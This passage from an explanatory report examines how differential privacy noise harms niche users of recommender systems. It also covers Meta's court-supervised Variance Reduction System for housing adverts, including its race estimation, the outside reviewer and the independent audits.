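| Epsilon | Chance of keeping a true like | Chance of turning a blank into a like |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At epsilon 1, a like is 2.7 times (0.73/0.27) as likely to appear if it is real as if it is not, which is the maximum ratio the definition allows. At epsilon 0.1, a real like is barely more likely to be kept than lost.

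The noise can erase a short history completely. At epsilon 0.1, a person with three likes has an 11% chance of losing all of them, while for a person with twenty the chance is less than one in a million. People with unusual tastes also lose accuracy, because collaborative filtering relies on overlap between people's likes. If only two residents like early music, there is a 28% chance that both likes survive. If 500 people like the same famous band, about 260 of those likes survive, which is enough for the program to work out what else the band's fans enjoy.

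### Noise during training

A service can instead train on true records and add noise to the training. A recommender learns by adjusting its embeddings and other numbers in many small steps. At each step it takes a batch of records and works out a gradient for each one, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error on that record. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, changes this process in two ways. It clips each gradient *g* so that its length is at most a chosen limit *C*:

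clipped *g* = *g* / max(1, length of *g* / *C*)

With a limit *C* of 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, shrinks to (0.6, 0.8), while a gradient of (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is. The training method then combines the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to *C* before updating the model. Clipping limits the effect of any one record, and the noise hides what is left of it. A separate calculation adds up the privacy loss over all the steps. The guarantee is slightly looser because it adds a tiny allowance, δ (delta), to the right-hand side of the inequality.

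Users with unusual tastes are again at a disadvantage. The model predicts their choices badly, so their gradients tend to be long and clipping shortens them the most. Few other users share their tastes, so the noise can also outweigh their combined effect on the model. Suppose that after clipping, 200 records in a batch pull an embedding in one direction with a strength of 1 each, and three records pull it in another with the same strength. If the noise added to their sum has a typical size of 4, it hardly affects the total pull of the 200 but is larger than that of the three.

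The two methods protect people from different parties. A phone can add noise to its owner's records before sending them, so the company never sees the true history. With DP-SGD, the company holds everyone's true history and protects it only from people who see the finished model or its recommendations. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, written for the US standards agency NIST, warn that a leak of the raw data completely cancels the guarantee.

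### Niche users and popularity lift

In *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Recommendation Accuracy and Popularity Bias*, Müllner, Lex and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of adding noise to records of films (MovieLens-1M), music (Last.fm) and groceries (Amazon). They trained three recommenders, LightGCN, MultVAE and ENMF (a neural form of matrix factorisation), on the true records and then on noisy ones, at seven values of epsilon from 5 to 0.01.

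At epsilon 0.1, more than 99.99% of users got a different list of ten items, but a list counts as different if even one item changes. Even at epsilon 5, when more than 99% of true likes survive, at least 97% of users got a different list. Some of that change probably comes from retraining, since a neural recommender trained twice on the same data rarely produces identical lists. The size of the change is better evidence of the noise's effect. At epsilon 0.1, the old and new lists shared at most about three items on average, and fewer than one for some recommenders.

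At epsilon 0.1, recall (the share of relevant items found) fell by at least 37% for films, 48% for music and 57% for groceries. Grocery shoppers averaged 22 records, compared with 95 for film viewers and 116 for music listeners, and their recall had already dropped at epsilon 5. Müllner and colleagues suggest that short histories caused the grocery shoppers' losses, which is consistent with the mathematics of randomised response.

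To measure popularity bias, they used popularity lift. An item's popularity is the share of all users who interacted with it, and the lift for a group of users is

lift = (average popularity of recommended items − average popularity of items in users' histories) / average popularity of items in users' histories

If the films a group usually watches have each reached 5% of users, and the films recommended to it have each reached 12%, the lift is (12 − 5)/5, or 1.4. A lift of zero means the recommendations are as popular as what the group already watches. Müllner and colleagues compared niche users, the fifth of users with the smallest share of popular items in their histories, with the fifth who had the largest share. The table shows the lift for LightGCN on films.

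| Epsilon | Niche viewers | Mainstream viewers |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1.16 | 0.73 |

Without noise, this recommender served niche viewers slightly better than mainstream ones, but at epsilon 1 it exaggerated popularity much more for niche viewers. The other recommenders were mostly worse for niche users even without noise, and the gap generally grew as noise increased. On the grocery data, MultVAE's lift rose from 1.4 without noise to 7.5 at epsilon 0.1 for niche shoppers, and from 0.2 to 2.3 for mainstream shoppers. MultVAE was an exception on the music data, where its lift was lower for niche listeners than for mainstream ones.

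The false likes help explain the pattern, because the noise spreads them almost evenly over all items. At epsilon 0.1, each film in the training data gets nearly 50 false likes. A film with ten true likes keeps about five of them, so roughly nine out of ten of its recorded likes are false. A film with a thousand true likes keeps about 525 and is still obviously popular. The noise destroys most of the information about who likes obscure films but barely changes which films look most popular, so a recommender trained on this data defaults to the popular ones.

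The experiment used a shortcut that makes the noise look less harmful to accuracy than it is. If a viewer likes 50 of 3,500 films, full randomised response at epsilon 1 would keep about 37 of those likes and add about 930 false ones. To save computation, Müllner and colleagues picked only one film without a like per true like as a candidate for a false like, which would add about 13 for this viewer. Anyone who sees a film in that noisy history can be 73% sure that the viewer really liked it. Under a true epsilon of 1, seeing the film could raise an observer's estimate of that chance from 1.4% to no more than 3.8%. A service that wanted the stated guarantee would need far more noise, and its users would probably lose more accuracy than those in the experiment did.

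### When noise made lists less popular

Parsarad and Wagner (2025), in *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems*, compared adding noise to the records with adding noise during training. They used MovieLens-1M and Yelp reviews of Arizona businesses to test four recommenders: two forms of matrix factorisation (SVD and BPR), a variational autoencoder, and neural collaborative filtering (NCF), which combines matrix factorisation with a neural network. They called users niche if fewer than half the items in their histories were popular, blockbuster users if more than 85% were, and diverse otherwise.

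With training noise at an epsilon near 1, NCF lost less than 10% of its accuracy. The matrix factorisation models lost more, and the autoencoder did worst, particularly on the sparse Yelp data. Niche users had the lowest NDCG, a measure of ranking quality, with every model on both datasets. With NCF and training noise, they scored about 0.4 on films, and diverse users about 0.7. Raising epsilon, which weakens privacy, soon stopped helping niche users, so noise cannot be the only reason for their poor recommendations. Most of the accuracy regained this way came from better ranking of popular items.

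Strong training noise reduced popularity lift, often to below zero, so users got items less popular than the ones they usually chose. Parsarad and Wagner attribute this more even exposure to the loss of accuracy, because a model that has learned little cannot distinguish popular items from unpopular ones. The lower lift may therefore not help niche users or small sellers, although it looks like the opposite of what Müllner and colleagues found. The explanation can be checked against the MovieLens figures in the 2024 study, where the average film had reached 2.7% of users but the films in an average viewer's history had reached about 12.7%. A list drawn at random would therefore have a popularity lift of about −0.8, even though it was not matched to anyone's tastes.

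NCF has the opposite problem. When the noise was weaker, its lift for niche users rose above 2.5. It also recommended a much smaller range of items with training noise than without. On Yelp, the mix of business types it recommended differed more from users' histories than any other model's did. A company that looked only at the loss of accuracy would choose NCF, which may be a poor choice for anyone with unusual tastes.

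The different kinds of noise explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Noise in the records leaves item popularity visible, while strong noise in training can hide it along with everything else. But Parsarad and Wagner also tested noise in the records, partly on the same film data, and the lift barely changed, perhaps because they added less noise. They give a formula for turning blanks into false likes, but also write that they altered only positive feedback. If they only deleted likes at random, each film's relative popularity would hardly have changed.

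The studies also used different models and data. Only the autoencoder appears in both, in different versions. Müllner and colleagues counted above-average MovieLens ratings as likes, which gave them 575,000, while Parsarad and Wagner kept every rating of three stars or more, which gave them 836,000. Müllner and colleagues chose each model's settings on data without noise and reused them once noise was added, which may have made the noise more harmful. Parsarad and Wagner chose new settings for each method. They also defined niche users differently, and caution that an epsilon of 1 may not give the same protection for noisy records as for noisy training. So a company cannot use either result to predict what would happen in its own service. It is much safer to conclude that niche users are at a disadvantage, since both studies found this with most or all of their models.

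### Repairing the lists afterwards

*Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes three ways researchers reduce the accuracy lost to noise. They use extra data, such as other users' preferences, find the smallest amount of noise that still gives the privacy guarantee, or limit where they apply the noise. None of these methods is designed specifically for the users who lose the most accuracy.

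Yang, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-aware Differentially Private Collaborative Filtering*, compared the most active fifth of shoppers with everyone else, using Amazon reviews and Etsy click records. Active shoppers got better recommendations even without noise, and the researchers report that adding noise with DP-SGD widened the gap by 15–20%. In their detailed results, the gap grew by about 20% for ordinary matrix factorisation, but by 10% or less in most cases for a neural model.

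Their remedy, DP-Fair, has two stages. During training, it clips the gradients and adds noise to them, treating those for users and items separately. The two kinds can differ in size, so a single limit may clip one more than necessary. After training, it re-ranks each shopper's top 20 products and keeps ten, while limiting the gap in recommendation quality between active and inactive shoppers. The table shows NDCG, in per cent, for matrix factorisation on Etsy's home goods.

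| | All shoppers | Active | Inactive | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 11.57 | 15.17 | 10.73 | 4.44 |
| Training noise, epsilon 1 | 10.21 | 14.44 | 9.15 | 5.29 |
| DP-Fair, epsilon 1 | 10.61 | 13.55 | 9.87 | 3.68 |

DP-Fair restored almost half of the accuracy that inactive shoppers had lost to the noise. It also made active shoppers' recommendations less accurate, which accounts for part of the narrower gap between the two groups. Average accuracy still rose because inactive shoppers are 80% of all shoppers.

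Most of this improvement seems to come from how DP-Fair chooses the final lists, not from its new way of adding noise. Yang and colleagues also ran DP-Fair without noise, so that only the choice of lists could make a difference. The overall gain was larger without noise than at epsilon 1 for both models on all four sets of products. If the new way of adding noise had preserved much accuracy, the gain should have been larger with noise.

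As Yang and colleagues argue, the second stage can't weaken the privacy guarantee for the trained model, because it only rearranges the model's output. But to check the gap, the program needs data on who is active and which products each shopper really liked. If it takes this from the true records, the final lists depend on private data again, and the original guarantee doesn't cover them.

### Noise only on the most telling records

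*Meta-Learning and Targeted Differential Privacy* (Müllner, Kowald and colleagues, June 2026) describes a method that adds noise only to the records that most reveal a person's gender or age. The method first scores each item by how much more common it is in one group. If 30% of women and 10% of men have rated a film, its score for a woman is (0.30 − 0.10)/0.30, or 0.67, and for a man it is −0.67. It then adds noise to the highest-scoring part of each person's history, sometimes replacing a rating with a random rating of another item.

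They tested this by training a network to guess gender from MovieLens-1M histories and age group from book ratings. The guesses were least accurate when the program applied strong noise to the most stereotypical 70% of each history, which protected people better than adding noise to everything. About 60% of an average history was stereotypical for the user's group, so the random replacements made it more neutral. Adding noise to the remaining 30% replaced many records that were atypical of the group, such as a woman's ratings of films more common among men, and made the history look more typical again.

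Predicted ratings were about as accurate with targeted noise as with the same amount of noise on randomly chosen records. Targeting therefore gave better protection for about the same loss of accuracy. The team also used a recommender with meta-learning, in which a second network generates settings for each user. On films, strong noise on all the records raised this recommender's typical error from 0.69 to 0.76 stars, compared with a rise from 0.70 to 0.78 without meta-learning. Most of that advantage existed before any noise was added. The book results are less reliable. Noise at epsilon 2 cut the error by 37%, which seems more likely to reflect a poorly fitted original model than a real benefit of noise.

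Even strong noise on every film record lowered the accuracy of gender guesses only from 0.74 to 0.72, where chance is 0.5. As in the smoker example, hiding single records does little to hide a pattern that runs through the whole history. Targeting deals with the pattern more directly, but it gives no privacy guarantee for the records it leaves unchanged. It also requires the service to collect the trait it wants to hide, as Ganhör and colleagues' adversarial method does. Müllner and colleagues did not measure the effect on users with niche tastes. A woman who watches obscure films may lose quite a different amount of recommendation accuracy from a woman whose tastes are typical of women.

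### Training on users' own devices

Federated learning avoids collecting users' histories. The server sends the current model to users' phones. Each phone trains the model on its owner's records and sends back only the changes. The server averages the changes from many phones, updates the model and starts another round.

The changes can still reveal the history. Suppose Ben's phone trains the neighbourhood site's model on his ratings of the choir and the repair café. Only those two groups' embeddings get a non-zero gradient, so the server can identify the groups he rated. *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (2025) adds that the size of a change can show whether the rating was high or low. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025) describes research on leaks of sensitive attributes from federated recommenders.

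Phones can hide their real changes among changes for decoy items, encrypt them, or add noise. Decoys and noise reduce accuracy. Some designs also send less revealing information. In *FedCRF* (2026), phones share only item embeddings. In a test, an attacker did very badly at working out which items the same person had used, though the success rate varied with the data and a better attack might succeed. *Federated User Behavior Modeling for Privacy-Preserving LLM Recommendation* (2026) goes further, sharing only descriptions of items, with added noise, after swapping each for its nearest neighbour.

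Users who choose more privacy can also get worse recommendations. In *Graph Federated Learning for Personalized Privacy Recommendation* (2025), some users share their data and others keep it on their devices. Those who share generally get better recommendations, although the private users' results stay competitive.

Fairness is harder to achieve in a federated system because the server doesn't know who belongs to which group. In *No Prejudice! Fair Federated Graph Neural Networks for Personalized Recommendation*, Agrawal, Sirohi and colleagues let the server compare two groups without asking users directly which one they belong to. Every phone prepares two numbers for each group. If its owner is in the group, these are a score for how well the model served the owner and a 1 for membership. Otherwise, both are 0. The phone adds random noise to all four numbers before sending them. The server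 then estimates each group's average score by dividing the sum of its noisy scores by the sum of its noisy membership numbers.

The server then sends both averages to every phone. Phones in the worse-served group scale their training changes up, and phones in the better-served group scale theirs down, by factors of 1.5 and 0.5 when the fairness weight is 0.5. Each phone then clips the result and adds more noise.

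The noise in the averages matters most for small groups. If 10,000 phones each add noise with a typical size of 1, the noise in a group's membership total will typically be about 100, because noise in a sum grows with the square root of the number of phones. That hardly matters for a group of 5,000, but a group of 100 could appear to have 200 members or none. A system meant to find badly served minorities would often miss the smallest ones.

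Repeated rounds can also weaken the protection. If a phone draws new noise each time, the server can average the phone's messages to reduce the noise. After 100 rounds, the typical error in the phone's membership number falls from 1 to 0.1, so the server can easily tell a 1 from a 0. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that hiding membership completely would take so much noise that both fairness and accuracy would suffer.

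The reported gaps between groups are 47–99% smaller than in an earlier federated system, but most of that difference existed without the fairness term. On MovieLens-1M, the earlier system had a gender gap in error of 0.244 stars, while the new system had a gap of 0.042 without the term. Raising the fairness weight to 0.9 reduced the new system's gap to 0.037. The term had a larger effect on gaps between active and inactive users, which it roughly halved on the same data.

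Adding noise to protect the phones' changes raised the typical error by less than 2% on all three datasets shown. But on MovieLens-1M, the error was already about 1.2 stars without the noise, which is no better than always guessing the average rating, so the recommender had little accuracy to lose.

### Taste groups and protected groups

Most of these studies divide people by taste or by how much they use a service. Those that use gender mostly test how well noise hides it, not whether women lose more accuracy than men. None of the experiments compares ethnic groups. They show that noise harms people with short or unusual histories, and it is plausible that some minorities have more such people, but the size of that harm cannot be estimated from the results for niche film viewers.

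NIST warns that noise has a bigger impact on small groups and can create or amplify systemic bias. For example, a common way to publish a count at epsilon 0.1 adds noise with an average size of 10. On average, this causes an error of 1% for a group of 1,000 people and 100% for a group of ten.

Even an auditor who knew users' ethnicity would face this problem. Adding noise to a comparison of ethnic groups to protect users would make the figures for the smallest groups the least reliable. The same difficulty arises when a company estimates its users' race to check who sees its adverts.

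## Housing and job adverts: correcting delivery with estimated race

In January 2023, Meta began using estimates of its American users' race to change who sees housing adverts, under a settlement with the US government, which had accused it of discrimination. Meta's software acts as a recommender for these adverts. A landlord decides who is eligible to see an advert for a flat, and the software chooses which of those people see it, largely by predicting what each of them will click. The stakes are higher than in film recommendation, because a group that the software serves poorly misses out on homes and jobs.

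### How a neutral advert gets a skewed audience

Whenever a user is about to reach a space for an advert, the software holds an auction among the adverts whose chosen audience includes that user. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) explains that the advert with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advert. The quality score falls if people tend to hide or report it.

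Suppose a landlord bids $5 per click for an advert with a quality score of 0.02, and the software predicts that 2% of women and 1% of men will click. The advert's value is the bid times the predicted click rate, plus the quality score, which gives 5 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.12 for a woman and 5 × 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.07 for a man. If the best rival is a shoe advert worth 0.10 for everyone, only women see the landlord's advert, even though the landlord asked to reach both women and men.

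The same thing can happen when women and men are equally interested. If 1.5% of each group would click on the flat advert, it is worth 0.095 for everybody and beats a shoe advert worth 0.08. But a cosmetics advert aimed only at women and worth 0.12 would outbid it for every woman, and only men would see the flat advert.

Meta acknowledges that competition and differences in interest can both skew delivery. It also accepts that these interests may reflect past inequality, and gives the example of women who show less interest in physics careers because they have had fewer role models.

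After a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, Meta stopped people who advertise housing, jobs or credit from targeting by age, gender or postcode, and required any chosen location to have a radius of at least 15 miles. For users in the United States and Canada, it also set out to remove protected traits from the data that its delivery models use for such adverts. It looked for traits that users had stated and for data fields whose names suggested a protected trait. These searches would miss a proxy whose name did not suggest a protected trait, such as a history of clicks on hair products.

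### Testing with pairs of adverts

A skewed audience doesn't prove that the algorithm is at fault, because more white people than usual may have been online that day. In 2019, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues dealt with this by running adverts in pairs, so that outside factors affected both equally. If one advert reaches relatively more women than the other, the likely cause is how the platform's software treats that advert's content. Researchers using this method and later versions of it found that Meta's delivery of housing and job adverts was skewed by race and gender even when the target audience was balanced.

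Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who saw an advert, but *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) describes how researchers can infer it from location. North Carolina's public voter records include race, and Meta lets advertisers upload a list of people they want to reach. The researchers uploaded, for example, a list of Black voters from around Raleigh and white voters from around Charlotte. Meta reports where an advert appeared, so they could infer that viewers in Raleigh were Black and viewers in Charlotte were white. They then swapped the regions and repeated the test in case location itself affected the results.

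The study paired each for-profit college with a public college that was similarly selective and also offered online courses, then compared who saw their adverts. About 25% of students at for-profit colleges are Black, compared with 14% at public colleges. Even when the adverts used neutral images, Meta showed those for the for-profit colleges to relatively more Black users, and the difference was statistically significant for two of the three pairs. The skew was larger when the adverts followed the colleges' own style.

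For-profit colleges have long aimed their advertising at racial minorities, so the clicks from which Meta's software learns partly reflect that targeting. It would therefore be a weak defence for Meta to say that its software only follows people's interests.

### The 2022 settlement

In June 2022, the US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and settled within a week. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the complaint alleged that the algorithms that decide who sees housing adverts rely partly on protected traits. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law then allowed but a trivial sum for a company of its size. It also gave up a tool that let advertisers reach people similar to their existing customers, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

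The system started with American housing adverts. Austin (2023), Meta's vice president of civil rights, reported in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that the company had extended it to job and credit adverts by October 2023, although the settlement did not require this.

### The Variance Reduction System, step by step

The system needs a baseline to say what a fair audience would look like. An impression is one showing of an advert to one person. For each group, such as women, the baseline is the eligible ratio:

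eligible ratio = impressions received by eligible users in the group / impressions received by all eligible users

Both counts cover every advert on Meta's services over the past 30 days, so heavy users count for more. If 50 eligible men saw 100 adverts each and 50 eligible women saw 300 each, the eligible ratio for women is 15,000/20,000, or 75%, even though women are half of the eligible people.

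Once the advert is running, the system calculates a delivery ratio:

delivery ratio = this advert's impressions shown to the group / all this advert's impressions

It then compares the two:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|, summed over the groups

Variance here means the share of impressions that would have to move from one group to another for the audience to match the baseline, not variance in the usual statistical sense. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, and 40% of impressions go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 0.1, so a tenth of all impressions would have to move from women to men.

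The system does not adjust bids for the first batch of impressions. It then counts the viewers by age, gender and estimated race, and adds noise to the counts. If the counts have drifted from the baseline, a program called the controller multiplies the bid for some users. In the first example, a multiplier of 1.7 raises the flat advert's value for a man to 5 × 1.7 × 0.01 + 0.02, or 0.105, just above the shoe advert's. After another batch, the system counts again, and the controller keeps its strategy or tries a different one. Meta trained the controller beforehand in a simulated auction, rewarding it whenever the variance fell. When an impression would reduce the variance for gender but increase it for race, the controller has to weigh one against the other.

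The controller never receives anyone's age, gender or race, only a "user summary", a short list of numbers calculated from the content and adverts a person has interacted with. Meta presents this as a privacy protection, and it does keep demographic labels out of the auction. But the controller can move impressions towards men only if men's summaries differ from women's. Otherwise it would raise bids for both alike and leave the ratio unchanged. Meta concedes that the summaries probably correlate somewhat with demographic traits. The system depends on the same kind of correlation that let Ganhör and colleagues guess gender from film and music histories.

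### The targets and the reviewer

Under the settlement, Meta and the government agreed on coverage targets, which are the percentages of housing adverts whose variance must stay within 10% and within 5%. Not every advert has to match its baseline. The consultancy Guidehouse, an outside reviewer, checks the results every four months. The table compares the targets with the results for May to August 2024 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

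| | 300 or more impressions: target → result | 1,000 or more impressions: target → result |
|---|---|---|
| Gender variance within 10% | 90.2% → 93.7% | 91.7% → 95.1% |
| Gender variance within 5% | 78.3% → 86.3% | 84.5% → 89.0% |
| Race variance within 10% | 80.1% → 83.8% | 81.0% → 85.5% |
| Race variance within 5% | 56.8% → 64.0% | 61.0% → 68.8% |

Meta met every target, and Guidehouse's own calculations matched the company's exactly. Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta had supplied for each advert, so the match shows only that Meta did its sums correctly. Guidehouse also ran made-up data through Meta's process to test whether it worked properly, but it had no records of individual users to check the real totals against. Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and pays for it, with the government's consent.

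The table can't show how much the system improved delivery either, since many adverts might have met the limits without it. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Meta's engineers, provides better evidence. It compares delivery with and without the system in live tests and reports a significant improvement.

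The 10% limit is also much looser for small groups than for large ones. Suppose Black users account for 10% of an advert's eligible ratio and the advert reaches none of them. The other groups' shares are then 10 points too high in total, and the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 0.1, so the advert would still count as a success. Limiting each group's shortfall as a proportion of its own share would prevent this.

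### Guessing race from a surname and a postcode

Users state their own gender, but Meta has to estimate their race. It uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which combines census figures on surnames with census figures on where people live. For each race, the method calculates

score = share of people with the surname who are of that race × share of all people of that race who live in the postcode

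and divides each score by the total to get a probability. Suppose there are only two groups, and 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% Black. Suppose also that one in 10,000 of the country's white people live in a postcode, and four in 10,000 of its Black people. Leaving out the common factor of 1/10,000, the scores are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. The probability that a resident with that surname is Black is 1.6/2.2, or 73%.

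Meta applies a threshold of 50%, so this resident would count as Black. If 1,000 users all had the same 73% probability, Meta would count all of them as Black. Adding up their probabilities would give a better total of about 730.

More seriously, the errors follow a pattern. Estimates will usually classify a Black woman as white if she has a surname common among white people and lives in a mostly white suburb. An advert that reached Black people in mostly Black districts but missed those in mostly white suburbs could therefore look balanced. This seems especially likely with housing adverts, because where people live affects which homes they look at.

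Guidehouse confirmed on its made-up data that variance and coverage are sensitive to the choice of threshold, but accepted 50% because it is standard practice. The reviewer also examined several other sources of error:

- Differential privacy adds noise to the racial totals, which pushes some adverts over a limit and others back under it. In the period Guidehouse checked, more adverts sat just below the limits than just above, so the noise was more likely to make Meta's results look worse than better.
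- Meta doesn't let a noisy count fall below zero. This is sensible, but it can make the variance look too small for adverts with few impressions.
- Some impressions drop out of the count, for example when Meta doesn't know a user's gender or postcode, or when too few people live in a postcode for BISG to work.
- Meta estimates the eligible audience from a sample, normally of 6,000 users, and sometimes gets far fewer.

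Guidehouse looked closely at samples of 385 users or fewer, since 385 gives a margin of error of five percentage points. That standard is generous, because the stricter variance limit is itself only five points. Meta's software treats samples below 4,500 users as too small, and at 4,500 the margin is about 1.5 points. Guidehouse calculated that the small samples and missing impressions together could not have changed the verdict, because Meta had beaten its targets by more than the largest effect these problems could have had.

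### Measuring gaps without keeping labels

Meta's user database does not record anyone's race, whether stated or inferred. The system estimates race to produce totals, and it measures variance from the totals alone. Other companies have designed different ways to get group figures without storing individual labels.

Airbnb launched Project Lighthouse in 2020 to find out whether hosts turn down guests of some races more often than others. An outside partner looks at guests' profile photos and first names and records the race it thinks people would perceive. Airbnb anonymises its booking data by making each record look the same as several others, then adds the race labels. Its analysts can then compare acceptance rates without looking up individual guests. Perceived race is the right measure here because prejudiced hosts react to photos and names, but it is less clearly right for Meta, whose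 software learns mainly from what people do.

LinkedIn's method, published in 2024, starts from BISG and adds a survey in which some members state their own race. It uses secure two-party computation, which lets two parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data, and adds noise to the result. The survey improves on BISG alone because it can reveal regular miscounts of a group, as long as the members who answer resemble those who don't.

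Airbnb and LinkedIn designed these methods for measurement, but Meta also acts on its measurements in each auction. A total for the group isn't enough for that. Meta needs some information about the person viewing the advert, so its design has to include the user summaries. Another drawback of all three designs is that a person whose race the company has guessed wrongly has no label to look up and correct.

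### What the correction cost

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran the first independent test of the system in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They ran each advert twice, once labelled as a housing advert, which switches the system on, and once without the label. Running a real housing advert without the label would have broken Meta's rules, so they used six other adverts, including ones for a hair product, golf and two universities. Each advert ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white people and of women and men. They repeated every test on three audiences, for both race and gender, which gave 36 pairs of adverts.

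Without the system, the variance for race was above 10% in all 18 pairs that measured it. With the system, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance for gender had less room to fall, since it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs.

These figures are partly circular. Outsiders can't see the eligible ratio, so the researchers estimated it by averaging the delivery ratios of the adverts with the system on, and those adverts were bound to look close to their own average. The raw shares are more convincing. Black users received 60–65% of the hair product's impressions without the system and 43–44% with it, close to the 42% average for all the adverts the system had adjusted.

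With the correction on, the adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12%. Meta had written that changing the multiplier does not necessarily change what advertisers pay, because the price also depends on rival adverts and on quality, but in these tests advertisers paid more per person. One likely reason is that a fixed budget runs out sooner when the software uses it to show adverts to people whom a rival would have reached in the ordinary auction.

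Part of the extra cost may come from less accurate predictions. Imana and colleagues treat the system as the only difference between the two versions, but if Meta's own account is right, the housing label also removes sensitive data from the delivery models. The effect on the audience is clearer. When the researchers labelled the hair advert as a job or credit advert, which should remove the same data, 55–60% of its impressions still went to Black users.

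That result is troubling. Meta applies the system to job and credit adverts voluntarily, with no targets that a court can enforce, and in these tests the variance stayed above 10%, close to what it was without the system. The evidence comes from one advert tested on three audiences, so it can't show how job adverts fare in general, but it counts against letting the company set its own targets.

### Fewer people in both groups

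Imana and colleagues found a clearer case of levelling down with the hair advert than had appeared with the film recommenders. In four of six pairs, both groups saw less of the advert when the system was on. In a fifth pair, one group saw much less of it, and the other group's exposure did not rise by as much.

Unlike good film recommendations, advert impressions are limited. A $20 budget buys only so many, so some of what one group gains has to come from another. This can justify a loss for the group that was ahead, but not for both groups, and the settlement doesn't rule out both losing. Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that an advert's total impressions not fall.

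The settlement also counts impressions instead of people. In the researchers' extreme example, 100 men see an advert once each and one woman sees it 100 times, so the impressions are perfectly balanced. Real adverts won't be that lopsided, but showing an advert repeatedly to a few people is an easy way to fill a quota.

Coverage gives an advert with a thousand impressions the same weight as one with a million. To see how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues analysed 32,867 political adverts from 2024, for which Meta publishes figures. The largest 19% received 79% of all impressions. If housing adverts follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. There is no evidence that Meta does this, and the reviewer could show whether it does by reporting results separately for small and large adverts.

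In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, written for the advocacy group Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) points out that the system doesn't protect people on grounds such as disability or national origin, or against discrimination on a combination of traits. For example, suppose Black women, Black men, white women and white men each make up a quarter of the eligible audience, but half the people who see an advert are Black men and the other half are white women. The variance is zero for both gender and race, even though no Black women have seen the advert.

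### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues then tried a much simpler remedy. They split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In nearly all of 36 comparisons with the Variance Reduction System, the separate campaigns reached more people, for every group compared, and each person cost less to reach. Evening out delivery therefore doesn't have to shrink the audience as much as Meta's system does.

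The researchers warn that equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences. If it costs $12 to reach a thousand people in one group and $8 to reach a thousand in another, spending $10 on each will reach 833 people in the first and 1,250 in the second. But an advertiser can see how the money was split, which is impossible with multipliers that Meta doesn't disclose.

Advertisers could not adopt this on their own for real housing adverts, because Meta's rules for placing such adverts, *Special Ad Categories*, bar them from choosing a gender or setting their own bid multipliers. Imana and colleagues therefore suggest that Meta split the budget for advertisers, using the race estimates it already makes. They say fairly little about what this would mean for privacy. The present system needs race only to produce totals, while separate campaigns would have to sort each user into a racial group before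 showing them the advert. Anyone whose race BISG got wrong would be assigned to the wrong group's budget.

The number of groups would also grow quickly. Two genders, four racial categories and six age bands would require 48 campaigns, so a $20 budget would leave about 42 cents for each. The idea seems most useful for large advertisers working with a few broad groups, and as a benchmark that Meta's system ought to be able to beat.

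Another approach would not use race in delivery. Imana and colleagues suggest letting people switch off the prediction of "relevance" for housing, job and credit adverts while keeping it for everything else. This would remove the skew that comes from predicted clicks, at least for those who used the switch. It would not remove the skew that arises when other advertisers, such as a cosmetics company, outbid a landlord to reach women.

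### After the court's oversight

Court oversight of the settlement was due to end on June 27, 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Neither the department nor Meta appears to have announced whether the system has kept running since then. The department last updated its case page in January 2025, and the latest reviewer's report there dates from December 2024. Austin promised that Meta would keep posting the reports, but the newest update on Meta's page is from December 2023.

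The limits on advertisers are better documented. Meta's rules for housing, job and finance adverts, updated in May 2026, still restrict targeting by age, gender and location but don't mention the Variance Reduction System. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms and policies, recorded that Meta's help page on these categories was still online in late August. The rules for advertisers therefore seem to have outlasted the court's oversight, but it is unclear what has happened to the system that corrects delivery.

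An outsider could check fairly cheaply whether the system still works. The hair-product test for race cost $120, for three pairs of adverts at $20 per advert. If the version with the housing label again reached the same mix of people as the one without, the system would probably be off or much weaker.

### Job adverts in the Netherlands

European regulators have begun to apply their own equality laws to advert delivery. In 2025, the Dutch equality body, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary had discriminated by gender in showing job adverts to Dutch users. The women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann brought the complaint, and one of its lawyers, Berty Bannor, describes the case in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (October 2026).

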